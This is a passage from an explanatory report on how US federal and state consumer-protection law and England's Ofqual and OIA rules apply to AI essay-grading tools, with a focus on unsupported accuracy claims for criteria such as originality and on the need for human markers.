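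The order binds only Workado, but a grading vendor could easily make the same mistake, for example by advertising its accuracy on a state exam rubric to teachers who write their own criteria. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

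The test case comes out differently depending on what the vendor tells teachers.

| What teachers see | Likely position under the FTC Act |
|---|---|
| "Scores originality as accurately as a teacher" | A specific claim without evidence, much like Workado's |
| "Marks against any criterion" | Deceptive if reasonable teachers take it to mean that the scores are accurate |
| No claim about originality, but a normal-looking score | Deceptive only if the silence implies that the score is fit for use |
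| "Originality of thought: 2 (not tested)" | Probably not deceptive, unless the advertising contradicts it |

The law thus gives vendors a reason to avoid unsupported claims, but no general duty to test a criterion or publish the results.

### Changes in FTC policy

The FTC has since become more cautious about holding AI companies responsible for what customers might do. It set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the agency considered the order an undue burden on innovation. A grading vendor might similarly argue that scoring originality was the teacher's idea. That argument wouldn't defend the vendor's own advertising, which was the issue in Workado's case.

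On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, with comments due by 31 July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system towards undisclosed objectives instead of the ones consumers request or reasonably expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier AI cases, which mostly concerned claims about what products could do.

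The FTC's proposed policy statement assumes that consumers generally use AI to get accurate results, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A teacher could cite that premise to argue that a score implies accuracy. But the proposal targets intentional steering, so it might cover a vendor that secretly raised every score to get fewer complaints. It fits poorly with a vendor that doesn't know whether its tool can recognise an original thought.

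### State laws

State laws on AI in schools have tended to regulate schools rather than vendors. A 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards and public universities to adopt policies on using AI for teaching and assignments. Ohio's 2025 budget law required school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026. A district could use its policy to demand accuracy figures before it buys a tool, but neither law requires vendors to publish them.

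Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further, requiring developers of certain high-risk systems, including some used in decisions about educational opportunities, to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. It is doubtful that one classroom score would have counted as such a decision. The state has since repealed and replaced the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

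In its proposal, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides state rules that would force a company to deceive consumers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes this as an argument from direct conflict, since the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law. The argument would be weak against a state law that required accuracy figures for each criterion, because such a law would give users more information without changing the tool's scores.

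States also have general laws against deceptive business practices. Many of these laws let customers sue, which the FTC Act does not. For a criterion like "originality of thought", they may therefore be more useful to a customer than any law about AI, although whether they protect schools or teachers varies by state.

### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

In England, the exam regulator Ofqual oversees the organisations that award qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. It wrote to all of them in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that marking decisions require human judgement, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair.

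The rule against using AI as the sole marker follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* gives as "a person who undertakes marking". Gateway, an awarding body, adds that the rule also applies when a school or college marks work for one of its qualifications. The rule doesn't cover ordinary homework.

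Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) repeated the position in January and described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It was more positive about using AI to check human marking and train new markers. On 16 July 2026, Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper with one that puts more emphasis on innovation. But the new paper is a statement of approach, and the requirement for a human assessor comes from the rules. RM, which is adding AI marking to its own platform, still describes Ofqual's requirements in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* as slower to allow AI marking than some other countries would like.

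Ofqual also wrote in January that the evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking and that each use needs "context-specific evidence". Of all the official positions, this is the closest to a call for evidence on each criterion. But the burden falls on exam boards, and a vendor that sells to teachers for classroom use has no duty to Ofqual to publish anything.

Ofqual's rule doesn't apply if the history teacher uses the tool's originality score on a practice essay, but she can't let the tool alone decide the mark for coursework in a regulated qualification. An exam board that wanted to use such a score in its marking would need evidence for that subject and task, which the vendor doesn't have.

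Ofqual's rule doesn't cover universities, but their students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which by law can't review matters of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking could weaken universities' protection from such reviews. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a student can ask whether an expert formed an opinion on their work.

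In one OIA case, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI detector. A university would find it harder to use that defence if its official process began with an AI score.

Universities would normally expect an expert to judge originality. If a lecturer read the dissertation and decided that a 2 was fair, the university could still rely on academic judgement. But if she only clicked "approve" on the tool's 2, the student would have grounds to argue that nobody with the necessary expertise had judged the work.
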